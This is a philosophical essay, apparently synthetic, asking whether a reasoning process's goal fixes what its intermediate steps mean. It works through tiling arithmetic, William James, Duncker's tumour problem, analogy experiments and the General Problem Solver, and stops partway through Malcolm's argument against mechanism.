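# Does the Goal of a Reasoning Process Fix What Its Intermediate Steps Mean?

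## The question and the distinctions it needs

Reasoning is a series of steps towards a result, such as an answer, a proof or a decision, and people usually reason for some purpose. Some philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists hold that this purpose determines what each step is about. Others hold that it determines only what each step is used for, so the same step would have meant the same thing if it had been used for another purpose.

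A tiler covering a floor with twelve rows of fifteen tiles writes "12 × 15 = 180" to work out how many tiles he needs. A music teacher writes the same line to work out how many minutes twelve quarter-hour lessons will take. The marks and the arithmetic are the same, but "180" means a number of tiles for the tiler and a number of minutes for the teacher.

The two people have different purposes, but they also got their numbers in different ways. The tiler got 12 by counting rows and 15 by counting tiles, while the teacher took 12 from a timetable and 15 from the length of a lesson. The numbers therefore already stood for something before either person multiplied them. So we can't tell from the example as it stands whether the difference in meaning comes from the purposes or from the facts and earlier steps that came with them.

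Suppose the tiler already has his tiles and multiplies only to settle a bet about the size of the floor. His purpose has changed, but "180" still refers to a number of tiles. This case is easy because nothing he has done gives the figure another meaning.

### Content, vehicle and force

The *content* of a thought, symbol or internal state is what it is about and how it represents that thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the examples of a thought about a piano, which picks out a piano, and a belief that today is rainy, which is about today's weather. Content also makes a state true or false, accurate or inaccurate. If the tiler has miscounted his rows, his line is false as a claim about the floor, and no fact about music lessons could make it false. As a rough check, two steps differ in content if different facts would make them false.

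A *vehicle* is a physical state or mark that carries a content. Voltages, patterns of neural firing and written words can all be vehicles. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates the distinction between vehicle and content with a device that adds. Whenever the device enters one physical state and then another, the two together cause it to enter a third. If numbers are assigned to the states in the right way, the third state's number is always the sum of the other two. The states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents.

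Nothing in the adding device concerns tiles or minutes, and Egan distinguishes content of that sort from mathematical content. *Mathematical* content is the numbers, vectors and so on that a mechanism's states stand for. *Cognitive* content is the things in the world that those states stand for when the mechanism serves a particular task. In one of her examples, a model of reaching, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the object. A mariner could perform the same subtraction to plot a course from the ship to buried treasure. She holds that if a mechanism served a different capacity, the cognitive content of its states would change but their mathematical content would not. Likewise, "180" stands for the number 180 in both notebooks, and the dispute over purposes is about the tiles and the minutes.

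Egan's view supports a role for purposes less than it seems to. A mechanism that moves from one job to another usually gets new inputs and feeds new processes, so more than its purpose has changed. Also, on her account the theorist assigns cognitive content to explain some capacity, so the content depends partly on the theorist's purposes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on mental representations, objects that accounts of this kind explain what a brain state represents for scientists, when they were supposed to explain what it represents for the creature that has it.

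*Force* is what someone does with a content, such as asserting it, supposing it, asking about it or commanding it. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" share one proposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out, but differ in force. The tiler could write his line as a result, or as a guess before he has checked the rows, and the same facts would make it true either way. A new goal often brings a new force, which is easy to mistake for a new content.

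Not everyone separates force from content in this way. Some theories of representation treat "imperative" content, whose function is to get something done, as a kind of content in its own right. Schmitz disputes one of the arguments for separating force from content at all. Gottlob Frege noticed that answering "yes" to a question amounts to an assertion, and he inferred that the question must contain a thought without force, which the answer then asserts. Schmitz thinks the same fact fits better with the view that questions operate on whole assertions. If he is right, the question contains an assertion rather than content without force, but one can still ask whether a new goal would change what that assertion is about.

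### The whole train of thought and the single step

Some philosophers give purposes a large part in reasoning without making any claim about the content of its steps. McHugh and Way, in *What is Reasoning?*, argue that reasoning has a built-in aim, to arrive at fitting attitudes, and that this aim fixes the standards for reasoning well. *Who is a Reasoner?* explains reasoning by its contribution to settling an inquiry, and denies that reasoning must be conscious and explicit. Both proposals are about the process as a whole, so one could accept either and still think that the tiler's earlier step "each row has fifteen tiles" is about rows and tiles, whatever he wants the total for.

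To *individuate* something is to settle what makes it the thing it is, and so when two items count as the same. The tiler and the teacher took the same step if we go by the marks and the arithmetic, but different steps if we go by the job each was doing. If we define a step as part of a particular project, every new goal produces a new step by definition. Purposes then seem important, but we have learned nothing about whether they affect content. To avoid this, we can pick out the step by its vehicle and the mechanism that produced it, and only then ask what it is about.

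That remedy works only if one can identify a vehicle without first knowing its content. Egan attributes to Jerry Fodor and others the view that mental states have their contents essentially, so a state with a different content would be a state of a different type. Someone who holds this view can still pursue the question by asking whether the same vehicle, under a new goal, would belong to a different type of mental state.

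### Three claims about what a goal does

The *goal of the process* is what the whole sequence is for. Three claims about its effect on the steps need separating.

- The *role claim*: the goal fixes what a step is for, and leaves its content alone.
- The *selection claim*: the goal picks one content among those that the mechanism and its surroundings leave open.
- The *strong claim*: the goal by itself fixes the content of each step.

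On the role claim, "180" is a number of tiles because of where the tiler's figures came from. His purpose explains why he counted the rows, but it doesn't otherwise affect what the line means. On the strong claim, "180" is a number of tiles because he wanted to know about tiles, and it would have been a number of minutes if he had wanted minutes, whatever he had counted. What follows from the selection claim depends on how much we include in the surroundings. The line by itself could be about anything that comes in fifteens, so the goal has many readings to rule out. If we also include his counting of the rows, almost no other readings remain.

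A change to the floor example shows where the claims differ. Suppose that each tile takes exactly one minute to lay, and that the tiler knows this. On Monday he counts, multiplies and gets 180, to find out how many tiles to buy. On Tuesday he does the same calculation to find out how long the job will take. Under the role claim, "180" counts tiles on both days, and on Tuesday he takes another, unwritten step from 180 tiles to 180 minutes. Under the selection claim, "180" could count tiles on Monday and minutes on Tuesday, since both readings were available to him. Under the strong claim, it also counts tiles on Monday and minutes on Tuesday.

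The strong claim and the selection claim differ in a case where each tile takes two minutes to lay and the tiler, who knows this, is distracted. He wants to know how long the job will take, writes "12 × 15 = 180" and stops, although the right answer is 360 minutes. On the strong claim, his line means that the job takes 180 minutes, which is false. On the role claim, it means that the floor has 180 tiles, which is true, and his mistake is to take this for the answer. The selection claim agrees with the role claim here, because nothing he has done connects the count with minutes, so tiles are the only candidate for what he is counting.

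Defenders of the role claim can borrow Robert Cummins's distinction between a representation's *target*, the thing it is aimed at, and its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses a crumpled piece of paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The target is the paper, and the content is *cat*. In the same way, the tiler's purpose might set the length of the job as his target and leave "180 tiles" as the content of what he wrote. Donald Davidson has a similar thesis about language, that words with a conventional meaning can serve any number of purposes outside language. But his thesis is about public words with settled meanings, and it doesn't follow that a brain state or a voltage has a meaning settled before it is used.

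Taken literally, the strong claim is hard to believe. It implies that a tiler who wrote "12 × 15 = 180" while trying to find the price of grout would have written something about the price of grout. Its defenders will probably want to restrict it to steps that suit the goal. But then a step's suitability helps fix its content, and the restricted claim is much closer to the selection claim.

### The test

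The test for each case is to hold the step and its mechanism fixed, change the goal, and see whether the step's content changes. If it doesn't, the case fits the role claim. If it does, we then need to ask whether the goal only settled which of several already open contents the step had, or could have given it any content at all.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment has the same design. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a clear, drinkable liquid that its inhabitants call "water" but that is chemically different from ours. People on both planets would describe their "water" in the same words, but Putnam argued that they are thinking about different liquids because their surroundings differ.

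Egan's version with a visual mechanism bears more directly on goals. The mechanism computes depth from small disparities between points in the retinal image, and on Earth its states correlate with the edges of objects. A physical duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently, has states that correlate with shadows. Both mechanisms help their owners see what is where. A theorist would ordinarily assign them different contents even though their task is the same, which counts against the idea that the goal alone fixes content. This objection is limited, because Egan allows that a theorist writing for readers on both planets could assign one broader content, "edgedows", that covers both edges and shadows.

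The test is hard to apply because goals rarely change on their own. A thinker with a new goal also attends to different facts, looks up different figures and uses the result differently. The tiler rings his supplier on Monday and his customer on Tuesday. Egan holds that a structure has its cognitive content only because of how the rest of the system uses it, and researchers usually individuate vehicles themselves by their effects on later processing. So even if the content of "180" did change between Monday and Tuesday, one could attribute the change to the later use rather than to the goal. It seems best to hold everything fixed up to and including the step, and to treat any later difference as a separate change.

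### Where a goal comes from

A goal can come from a thinker's intention, a designer's intention, a history of selection or training, or a representation of the goal inside the system.

The tiler's goal is a thinker's intention. A windscreen wiper gets its purpose from a designer. As Garson notes in *Function and Teleology*, manufacturers put wipers on cars because wipers clear water. Hearts have no manufacturer, but on the historical view Garson describes, creatures have hearts today because hearts in the past pumped blood. The thumping sound did nothing to keep hearts in existence, so making it is not their function. Learning and conditioning can give things functions in a similar way within a single lifetime. Teleosemantic theories tie content to functions, most often historical ones like these.

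On goals represented inside a system, Garson discusses the biologist Ernst Mayr, who called a process "teleonomic" when a program controls it. A program in this sense is coded information that leads the process towards an end. A thinker's intention presumably represents a goal too, but Mayr's programs are a separate entry on the list because they include stretches of DNA, which nobody intended and which belong to no thinker.

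These sources can conflict. Suppose the tiler does his sum on a timesheet and writes the number of tiles in a box for minutes. The form's designer meant the figure in that box to count minutes, but the tiler means it to count tiles, so anyone who says that the goal fixes the content has to say which goal.

Explaining all content by goals also risks circularity. An intention to find the number of tiles is already about tiles, and so is a stored representation of that goal. The explanation can't rely on intentions and represented goals throughout, because their contents need explaining too. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that functions that depend on what a designer or user intends cannot ground the most basic kind of content. The remaining options are functions that come from selection or training. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*,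 the main objection to these is that they are too indeterminate to yield one definite content. The role claim doesn't face these problems because it doesn't say that goals produce content.

A *mechanistic account* explains thinking by its parts, their activities and their organisation, without treating purposes as causes. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Purposes seem hard to fit into such an account because the end lies in the future, while every part of a mechanism works from what is already there. The finished floor cannot cause the tiler to multiply, because it does not exist yet. A present representation of the floor could, and a past history of selection can explain why a part exists. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive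 Science's entry on mechanistic explanation reports that it is still contested whether this kind of causal account can cover everything that people explain by purposes.

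## William James's thinkers who reach one conclusion by different routes

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher and psychologist William James describes several thinkers who start from the same experience, A, and reach the same practical conclusion, Z. One thinks in English words, another in German; one thinks mostly in visual images, another in images of touch. Some reach the conclusion in a few quick leaps, others hesitantly and in many small steps. James suspects that each would be astonished to see how little a neighbour's mind resembled his own. Yet he holds that they have all had "substantially the same thought" because they reach the same conclusion.

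In the example of the floor with twelve rows of fifteen tiles, James's A is the sight of the floor and his Z is the decision to buy 180 tiles. An English tiler mutters "twelve fifteens", a German tiler mutters "zwölf mal fünfzehn", and a third pictures the rows filling up one after another. These three have plausibly had the same thought. That might be because they reached the same conclusion, or because they did the same calculation in different media, and only the first explanation gives the conclusion any special importance.

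### Topic and fringe

According to James, all deliberate thinking has a *topic* around which its parts revolve. Often the topic is a problem, which he describes as a gap the thinker is trying to fill. He compares it to a forgotten name. We can't recall the name, but we reject wrong suggestions at once, and trying to recall "Spalding" feels different from trying to recall "Bowles". Similarly, someone working on a problem doesn't have the answer yet but can feel that some thoughts bring it nearer and others are beside the point.

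The *fringe* of a thought is its felt relation to things of which the thinker is only dimly aware, including the topic. James likens it to the overtones that make one note sound different on different instruments. For reasoning, the most important part of the fringe is a sense of being on the right or wrong track. Words and pictures can both have this sense, so he thinks the medium matters little. He considers the objection that words and pictures are too different for this to hold, since words can rhyme and pictures can't. He answers that this is true of words as mere sounds, but that long association has given the words we understand links to one another and to the conclusion that parallel the links among pictures.

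This part of the theory fits a mechanistic account well, because James attributes the sense of direction to brain processes that have already begun. When someone reciting the alphabet gets to *d*, the processes for *e* and *f* are already faintly active. His evidence includes slips in which a speaker puts a syllable from an upcoming word into the current one. The slips are useful because James admits that introspection is a poor guide here. He compares stopping a thought to inspect it to catching a snowflake in a warm hand. But the slips show only that the speaker is preparing the next few words. A person can do that with no idea where an argument is going, and James observes that people can read a book aloud with fine expression while understanding almost none of it.

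James also believes that a whole sentence is in the speaker's mind during each of its words. Someone who says "the pack of cards is on the table" is already thinking of the table, though less distinctly, when he says "cards". But this speaker knows what he is going to say, whereas the tiler who is still multiplying doesn't know that the answer is 180. The tiler's steps can therefore be related only to the gap where the answer will go.

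### Static and dynamic meaning

James says a word has a *static* meaning when taken by itself. For "table" this is the sensory images the word calls up, and for "fallacy" it is the other words that make up a definition. When someone follows the word in a sentence, it also has a *dynamic* meaning, which is usually just a feeling that it suits or doesn't suit the context and the conclusion. James uses this distinction to explain G. W. F. Hegel's dictum that pure being is identical with pure nothing. The two terms are alike statically because neither calls up an image, but when people use them in a sentence, the feelings that accompany them, which James calls fringes, are opposed.

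"Being" and "nothing" are opposed in every argument, whatever its goal, because of how people have learned to combine the words. So although the two terms differ only in use, this example gives less support than it seems to for the idea that the direction of thought affects content. Dynamic meaning includes both how a word fits with the rest of the sentence and how it fits with the conclusion, and only its fit with the conclusion could depend on the goal.

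On that point James comes close to the role claim. He writes that the fringe gives an image its significance but leaves it "an image of the same thing it was before", now "freshly understood". Suppose the tiler pictures a row of fifteen tiles to work out how many to buy. Once the floor is laid, he pictures the row again to judge whether a cupboard will fit along it. He pictures the same row both times, but his sense of what it is good for has changed.

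In a stricter passage, however, James defines the *object* of a thought as everything the thinker has in mind at that moment, exactly as he thinks it. The object of "Columbus discovered America in 1492" is the whole sentence with its fringe, and Columbus is at most its topic. By this standard the tiler's two thoughts have different objects, because in one he is dimly aware of the row as bearing on a purchase and in the other as bearing on a cupboard. So a new goal changes the content of the whole thought, but apparently only by adding something about the goal. If the row has sixteen tiles, the tiler is wrong about the row both times. He could also be wrong, separately, about whether the row helps with the cupboard.

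### The comparison with algebra

James takes from the philosopher George Berkeley the idea that thinking is a kind of algebra. Each letter stands for some quantity, but the algebraist can proceed correctly without thinking of that quantity at every step. The Victorian writer George Henry Lewes, whom James quotes, extends this to words. A man who hears someone shout "a lion!" can be frightened without picturing one. James adds that the thinker must turn his last word back into images, just as the algebraist must give his last letter a value. Otherwise the thought remains "unrealized and pale".

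Berkeley's version favours the role claim. Each letter stands for a quantity from the start, even though the algebraist doesn't keep that quantity in mind. If the tiler lets *r* be the number of rows, *r* stands for that number in every line that follows, whatever he plans to do with the answer.

Lewes describes the operations as blank forms until someone assigns the values, which gives a goal a larger role in fixing what they mean. Someone could write *n* = *r* × *t* without anything particular in mind and decide later whether *r* and *t* are rows and tiles or lessons and minutes. Their purpose would then select one of several readings, as in the selection claim. It could do so only because the line was blank and had only what Egan would call mathematical content.

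Words in ordinary reasoning are rarely blank in that way. Lewes uses "values" to mean images and sensations, but a word can be about a lion without calling up any. The man who takes fright is mistaken if there is no lion, even though he pictured nothing. James had a friend who could not picture his breakfast table but knew that it had seated four people and that there was a coffee-pot on it. For such a person, the words "coffee" and "eggs" are still about coffee and eggs, and James argues that they can lead him to talk with the cook or pay a bill just as well as images would.

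### Where a train of thought ends and where it was heading

James conflates two ideas. One is that a whole train of thought is the thought it is because of its conclusion. The other is that a felt direction towards a conclusion gives each word its dynamic meaning. They are easy to confuse because he uses "topic" both for the problem a thinker starts with and for the conclusion the thinker reaches.

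One of James's own cases shows that the idea about whole trains of thought doesn't entail the idea about words. James says we may stumble on a conclusion by accident in a reverie, and he still counts it as the meaning of the train. Since nothing earlier in the reverie was heading for that conclusion, the earlier words can't have got a meaning from a felt direction towards it.

The two also differ when a thinker changes his mind. Suppose the tiler sets out to show that the 180 tiles in his van will be enough, but realises halfway through that some will break. His early steps were directed at a conclusion he never reached, so their dynamic meaning came from what he expected to find. On James's view, the train as a whole is the thought that the tiles will run out. If the actual conclusion determined what the early steps meant, their meaning would have changed after the tiler had finished thinking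 them.

Elsewhere in the chapter, James gives purposes a large part in reasoning. He says that to reason is to pick out the feature of a situation that leads to the right conclusion, and that different predicaments call for different features. This concerns which steps a thinker takes, so it is consistent with the role claim. James also offers no general theory of where content comes from. In his preface, he says that one of psychology's assumptions is that thoughts know a physical world, and he leaves it to metaphysics to ask how, but the strong claim needs an answer to that question.

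### A valid proof and a lucky fallacy

It is hard to believe that a shared conclusion is enough to make two trains of thought the same, because a valid proof and a lucky fallacy can end alike. Suppose that 16 of a floor's 64 tiles are cracked, and two tilers want to know what fraction to replace. One divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. The other crosses out the 6 in "16" and the 6 in "64", and also gets 1/4. His method is invalid, since with 26 cracked tiles it would give 1/2 when the true fraction is 13/32.

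An earlier statement of the view is especially vulnerable to this objection. In *On Some Omissions of Introspective Psychology*, an 1884 article in *Mind* that he partly reprinted in the chapter, James allows a train of images to take any form. "If they only bring us out right," James writes, "they are rational operations of thinking." By that standard, crossing out the sixes was a rational operation on this occasion. James was probably not considering bad arguments, since the passage is about whether people can think without words.

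In 1890 James worded this more carefully, describing Z as the conclusion "rationally inferrible" from A. This alone doesn't exclude the second tiler, because a quarter is rationally inferrible from 16 tiles out of 64, even though he didn't infer it rationally. But James also says that the essential things in thinking are the conclusion and the "scheme of relationship", so he can reply that two trains are the same thought only if their steps are also related in the same way. Dividing two numbers by 16 is a different relation from deleting a digit they share, so the tilers had different thoughts.

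On this reply, the conclusion alone no longer determines whether two trains of thought are the same. Sound routes can differ in their relations too. One tiler gets to 180 by adding two fifteens to ten fifteens, and another by counting every tile. James would have to call these different thoughts or explain which differences in the scheme matter. If he calls them different, his diagram covers only people who go through the same reasoning in different languages or images. That is a much less surprising claim than the original.

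The reply also depends on whether the scheme consists of felt relations or real ones. James mostly describes felt relations, and the tiler who crosses out sixes may feel just as sure of his way as the one who divides. But the chapter gives evidence that this feeling is unreliable. James says meaningless sentences can pass unchallenged if the grammar is right and the words belong together. He remembers a newspaper report in which the song of the birds made the air "moist, cool, and pleasant", and he quotes a 784-page book that uses phrases such as "atmospheric fruitage". When he scrambles a sensible sentence about Napoleon's exile, it sounds like nonsense. He concludes that nobody can draw a line between sense and nonsense by feeling alone.

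James's examples are anecdotes, and they aren't equally good. The sentence about the birds is silly but not meaningless, since we understand it well enough to see that it is false. The Boston book is a better example, but James grants that we can't tell what its author felt while writing it. Still, he is surely right that a person can read a sentence with a contented sense of getting somewhere, then find on a second reading that it meant nothing. If so, the feeling that words are leading somewhere is not enough to give them meaning. Similarly, a language model's written steps might help it reach an answer without meaning what they appear to mean.

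To deal with the lucky fallacy, then, James needs the real relations between the steps. Division relates the numbers that the numerals stand for, while a tiler who crosses out a 6 is operating on the numerals themselves. We can't tell which scheme a tiler followed without knowing what his steps were about, so we can't identify the scheme first and use it to work out their content. James might answer that steps get part of their content from their relations to one another. But 16/64 is related to 1/4 in the same way whether the tiler wants to order replacements or to complain to the manufacturer, so on this answer his goal doesn't help determine the content of his steps.

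## A partial solution to Duncker's tumour problem

James says that a reasoner picks out the feature of a situation that leads to the right conclusion. In *A qualitative (experimental and theoretical) study of productive thinking*, the German psychologist Karl Duncker (1926) thought that this left out the hardest part, which is explaining what leads a thinker to the helpful feature when every object has countless features. James had mentioned practical interests, aesthetic interests and the memory of similar cases. Duncker replied that a fighter with a huge store of weapons may still not know where his enemy is weakest.

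According to one theory of the time, the situation and the goal each call up associated ideas, and the thinker arrives at an idea that both call up. Duncker illustrates a weakness of this theory with the square of 9. The number 9 might call up 27, 36 and 81, and "square" might call up 25, 36 and 81, so the theory gives no reason to expect 81 rather than 36. He also thought that often neither the situation nor the goal alone suggests the helpful idea. In one of his problems, a soft metal ball bounces off a hard metal surface, and the task is to measure how much the ball flattens. One solution is to coat the surface with a thin layer of something soft. A bouncing ball doesn't suggest a coating until someone wants to measure the flattening.

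So Duncker thinks the goal strongly influences which steps a person takes. Some of his examples suggest that the goal also changes what the steps are about. He describes an ape that uses a blanket to pull a banana towards its cage, and says that a blanket used in place of a stick differs essentially from a blanket in a bedroom. But the ape has probably just noticed another property of the blanket, its reach instead of its warmth. Whether the blanket reaches the banana doesn't depend on what the ape wants.

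### The problem and one person's attempt

Duncker's best-known problem comes from his 1935 book, published in English in 1945 as *On Problem-Solving*. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays of high enough intensity will destroy it, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weaker rays harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue?

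Duncker published a record, or *protocol*, of one person thinking aloud about this problem for roughly half an hour. The person first suggested sending the rays down the gullet, then making the healthy tissue less sensitive with an injection, then operating to expose the tumour. Fourth, the person proposed lowering the intensity of the rays on the way, perhaps by turning them up fully only once they had reached the tumour. The experimenter objected to that example, and the person moved on to shielding the stomach walls, shifting the tumour and inserting a tube.

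The experimenter then asked, more generally, how one produces an effect in one place while avoiding it on the way there. The person answered that one neutralises the effect on the way, and added that this had been the idea all along. After several more hints, the experimenter asked how one could lower the intensity on the way. The person talked of diverting and spreading the rays, broke off, and then proposed sending a broad, weak bundle of rays through a lens that focused them on the tumour.

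Ordinary lenses don't focus X-rays, so a better version is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they cross at the tumour. Each beam is too weak to harm the tissue in its path, but their combined effect destroys the tumour. The person in the protocol had help, since the last hint more or less repeated their own fourth proposal. Still, the protocol shows that they had the general idea long before they found a way to carry it out.

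### Functional value

Duncker calls the way a proposal serves the goal its *functional value*. The lens and the crossing beams have the same functional value, because both keep the rays weak in the healthy tissue and make them strong in the tumour. He holds that people understand a proposal as a solution only when they grasp its functional value. Someone could memorise the sentence about crossing beams without seeing why it helps, and would not know what to do if, say, only one ray machine were available.

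Duncker thinks that people usually find the functional value first and the details later. He describes each stage as both a solution to the problem before it and a new problem to solve. Lowering the intensity of the rays on their way to the tumour is a partial solution in this sense, because it answers how to spare the healthy tissue but raises the question of how to lower the intensity.

The functional value of a proposal isn't part of its content. Proposals aren't true or false, but people can carry them out or fail to, so two proposals have the same content if the same events would count as carrying them out. Suppose a researcher doesn't care about curing the patient and wants to know whether the effects of rays add up where they cross. Like the doctor, she proposes sending weak beams from several directions so that they cross at the tumour. The same events would carry out both proposals,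 so their content is the same. But their functional values differ, because the doctor uses the crossing to concentrate the damage and the researcher uses it to test whether the effects add up.

The general proposal, "Lower the intensity on the way", is a harder case because it leaves the destination unstated. The earlier sentences of the problem seem to supply it, since they mention rays on their way to a tumour. A student who considered the proposal in order to reject it, and so show that the problem has no solution, would mean the same thing by "on the way". But the earlier sentences also state the goal of destroying the tumour, so one could argue that the goal supplies the destination. That would fit the selection claim, because the goal would determine which of the readings left open by the words is meant.

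Duncker can plausibly say that understanding a proposal as a solution means thinking something more than the proposal itself. The doctor also thinks that crossing beams would spare the healthy tissue and destroy the tumour. But that is a further thought with its own content, and its truth doesn't depend on what the doctor wants. Someone who hoped the patient would die could believe it too.

### How many people find the crossing beams

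Gick and Holyoak (1980) report in *Analogical Problem Solving* that only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects reached this solution, both after prompting. They attribute part of the difficulty to the word "rays", because people don't readily think of rays as divisible. When Duncker wrote "particles" instead, more people found the solution. The goal was the same with either word, so finding the solution depends on how people represent the means as well as on the goal.

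Gick and Holyoak wanted to know whether a story from a remote subject would help. In the story, a general must capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups and sends one down each road so that they all arrive at the same time.

In their first experiment, forty students thought aloud about the tumour problem, ten in each of four conditions. The first group read the story about dividing the army. The second read a version in which the general finds an open road, and the third read one in which he digs a tunnel under the mines. The experimenter told these three groups to try using their story as a hint and let them reread it. The fourth group read no story. All ten students who had read about the divided army proposed converging rays, and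 none of the ten without a story did.

The other stories had similar but weaker effects. After the open-road story, 70% suggested an open passage such as the gullet, compared with 20% of everyone else. After the tunnel story, 80% proposed operating or inserting a tube, compared with 43% of everyone else, even though the problem rules out an operation.

These figures show that people can use the analogy, but they overstate how readily people use it. If students did not produce the matching solution, the experimenter prompted them to reread the instructions and then, if necessary, reminded them to use the story. The scorers also counted ideas that students later rejected. In later experiments without a hint, the matching solution was much less common. According to Pedone et al. (2001), who summarise this study and a 1983 sequel, about 10% of people found the converging solution with no story,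 about 30% found it after reading the story, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint to use the story.

The analogy also helps separate functional value from content. The general's groups and the doctor's rays do the same job, since each delivers a large force to one place by routes that can bear only a small one. But sending soldiers to a fortress wouldn't count as carrying out the doctor's proposal. So two proposals can have the same functional value but different content. The reverse is true of the doctor's and the researcher's proposals, which have the same content but different functional values.

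Gick and Holyoak suggest that a reader might store the story more abstractly, as the principle that one should disperse a force and have it converge on its target. The general and the doctor could then have the same thought. But that thought is about forces and targets of any kind, and its content would be the same whether the reader used it for a siege or for a cure. The experiments don't settle whether people store the principle. The large effect of a hint suggests that many of them remembered the story without noticing that it applied.

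### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a computer program intended to solve problems roughly the way people do. Its main method, *means-ends analysis*, gives Duncker's partial solutions a mechanical counterpart. The program has descriptions of the current state and the goal, and a set of *operators*, which are actions that change one state into another. It also has a table of which operators reduce which kinds of difference.

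1. Compare the current state with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. If they don't match, pick the most important difference between them.
3. Choose an operator that the table links to that difference.
4. Check whether the current state allows the operator. If it does, apply it and go back to the comparison.
5. If something prevents the operator, set a *subgoal* of removing the obstacle, and use the same method on the subgoal.

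A subgoal has the two sides that Duncker described. Removing the obstacle is both a means to the original goal and a new problem to solve.

Macmillan's *Problem Solving*, a textbook chapter, applies this kind of analysis to the tumour problem. The difference between the patient's current state and the desired one is the tumour, and full-strength X-rays would remove it. They would also destroy the surrounding tissue, so the solver sets the subgoal of reducing the machine's dose. But a weaker dose leaves the tumour alive. The chapter then turns to analogies.

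Means-ends analysis gets stuck there because nobody has listed "divide the rays" among the available operators. A program can't choose an action it can't describe, so GPS doesn't fully answer Duncker's question about how people find the helpful feature. According to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell later focused increasingly on the limitations and inflexibility of GPS and related programs. The method works best on what Gick and Holyoak call well-defined problems, in which the starting position, the legal moves and the goal are all explicit. One of their examples is the Tower of Hanoi.

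### One move towards two goals

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, A, B and C. Three disks are stacked on A, with the smallest, disk 1, on top and the largest, disk 3, at the bottom. A player may move only the top disk of a stack, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose the player wants the whole tower on C.

GPS compares the position with the goal and finds all three disks on the wrong peg. If its designers have ranked the differences by size of disk, it starts with disk 3, which is on A and should be on C. The operator that removes this difference is moving disk 3 to C, but disks 1 and 2 are in the way. Disk 2 can't stay on A, where it covers disk 3, or go to C, where disk 3 has to go. So the program sets the subgoal of moving disk 2 to B. Disk 1 blocks that move if it is on A or B, so it has to go to C. Nothing prevents this, so it is the first move.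 The program continues in the same way and finishes in seven moves, the fewest possible.

| Move | What the move is for |
|---|---|
| Disk 1 from A to C | Lets disk 2 move to B |
| Disk 2 from A to B | Uncovers disk 3 |
| Disk 1 from C to B | Clears C for disk 3 |
| Disk 3 from A to C | Puts disk 3 in its final place |
| Disk 1 from B to A | Uncovers disk 2 |
| Disk 2 from B to C | Puts disk 2 in its final place |
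| Disk 1 from A to C | Completes the tower |

Now suppose the player wants the tower on B. By the same reasoning, with B and C exchanged, disk 1 should go to B first. Moving it to C is legal but off the shortest route, because the player would have to move it again, from C to B, and would need eight moves in all.

This puzzle allows a cleaner test than the tumour problem. Suppose someone puts disk 1 on C by hand and enters the new position into the program, which then starts with one of two goals. The program stores "disk 1 is on C" in the same form either way, and it stores the goal in a separate structure. If the goal is to build the tower on C, the program next moves disk 2 to B. If the goal is to build it on B, the program takes disk 1 off C again. But under either goal, the entry for disk 1 is correct if the disk is on C and wrong if it is somewhere else.

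This favours the role claim. The difference between role and content is visible even with one goal. In the seven-move solution, disk 1 moves to C twice, first to let disk 2 move and finally to complete the tower. The entry "disk 1 is on C" has the same content both times, although the two moves serve different subgoals. The program's closest equivalent to Duncker's functional value is its record of subgoals, which is also separate from the description of the disks.

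Force is also separate from content. The program can store "disk 1 on C" as part of the current position, where it works as a report, or as part of a subgoal, where it works as an instruction. It concerns the same disk and peg in both cases.

One kind of step in GPS does change its content with the goal. When the player wants the tower on C, the program records that disk 3 is on A and should be on C. If the player wants the tower on B instead, the program records that disk 3 should be on B. These records differ in content because they include the goal, but they are also different symbols, which the program computes by comparing the position with different goal descriptions. The goal works like a premise in an argument, where changing a premise changes what follows. This doesn't show that a new goal can change the content of a step while the symbols and the mechanism stay the same.

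GPS keeps the position and the goal separate because its programmers wrote it that way. It therefore proves that a mechanism can pursue a goal without the goal affecting the content of its other states, but not that human brains work this way. A system that learns its own internal states, such as a language model that plans ahead, might not separate the position from the goal as neatly.

### Whether a mechanism can have purposes

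GPS is also relevant to an older worry about mechanistic accounts of thinking. If electrical events in the computer explain every move, perhaps the goal explains nothing. Some philosophers have drawn this conclusion about people's goals.

Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), argues that to explain an action by its purpose is to say that it happened because the goal required it. He thinks such explanations are true only if the most basic laws of behaviour are about goals. If those laws were only about physical causes, behaviour would merely look purposive. Taylor regards the question of which kind of law holds as empirical.

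Taylor's requirement seems too strict. The basic laws that govern a computer are about electricity, yet GPS moves disk 1 to C because that move is needed to get the tower onto C. If the goal had required disk 1 on B, the program would have put it there. Taylor could answer that the program has only the purpose its designers gave it. That may be right, but this objection depends on where the purpose came from rather than on the basic laws being physical.

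In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), Norman Malcolm gives an argument that doesn't depend on what scientists discover. He imagines a man who climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof, and supposes that neuroscience can explain all the man's movements. The argument has four main steps.

1. The state of the man's brain and body, together with the laws of neuroscience, is sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
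2. So he would have made those movements whether or not he wanted his hat.
3. If he would have made them anyway, his wanting the hat doesn't explain them.
4. So if neuroscience can explain all human movements in this way, nobody ever does anything for a purpose.

Malcolm adds that this would make mechanism impossible to assert, because asserting is a purposive act. But this conclusion depends on the four steps before it.

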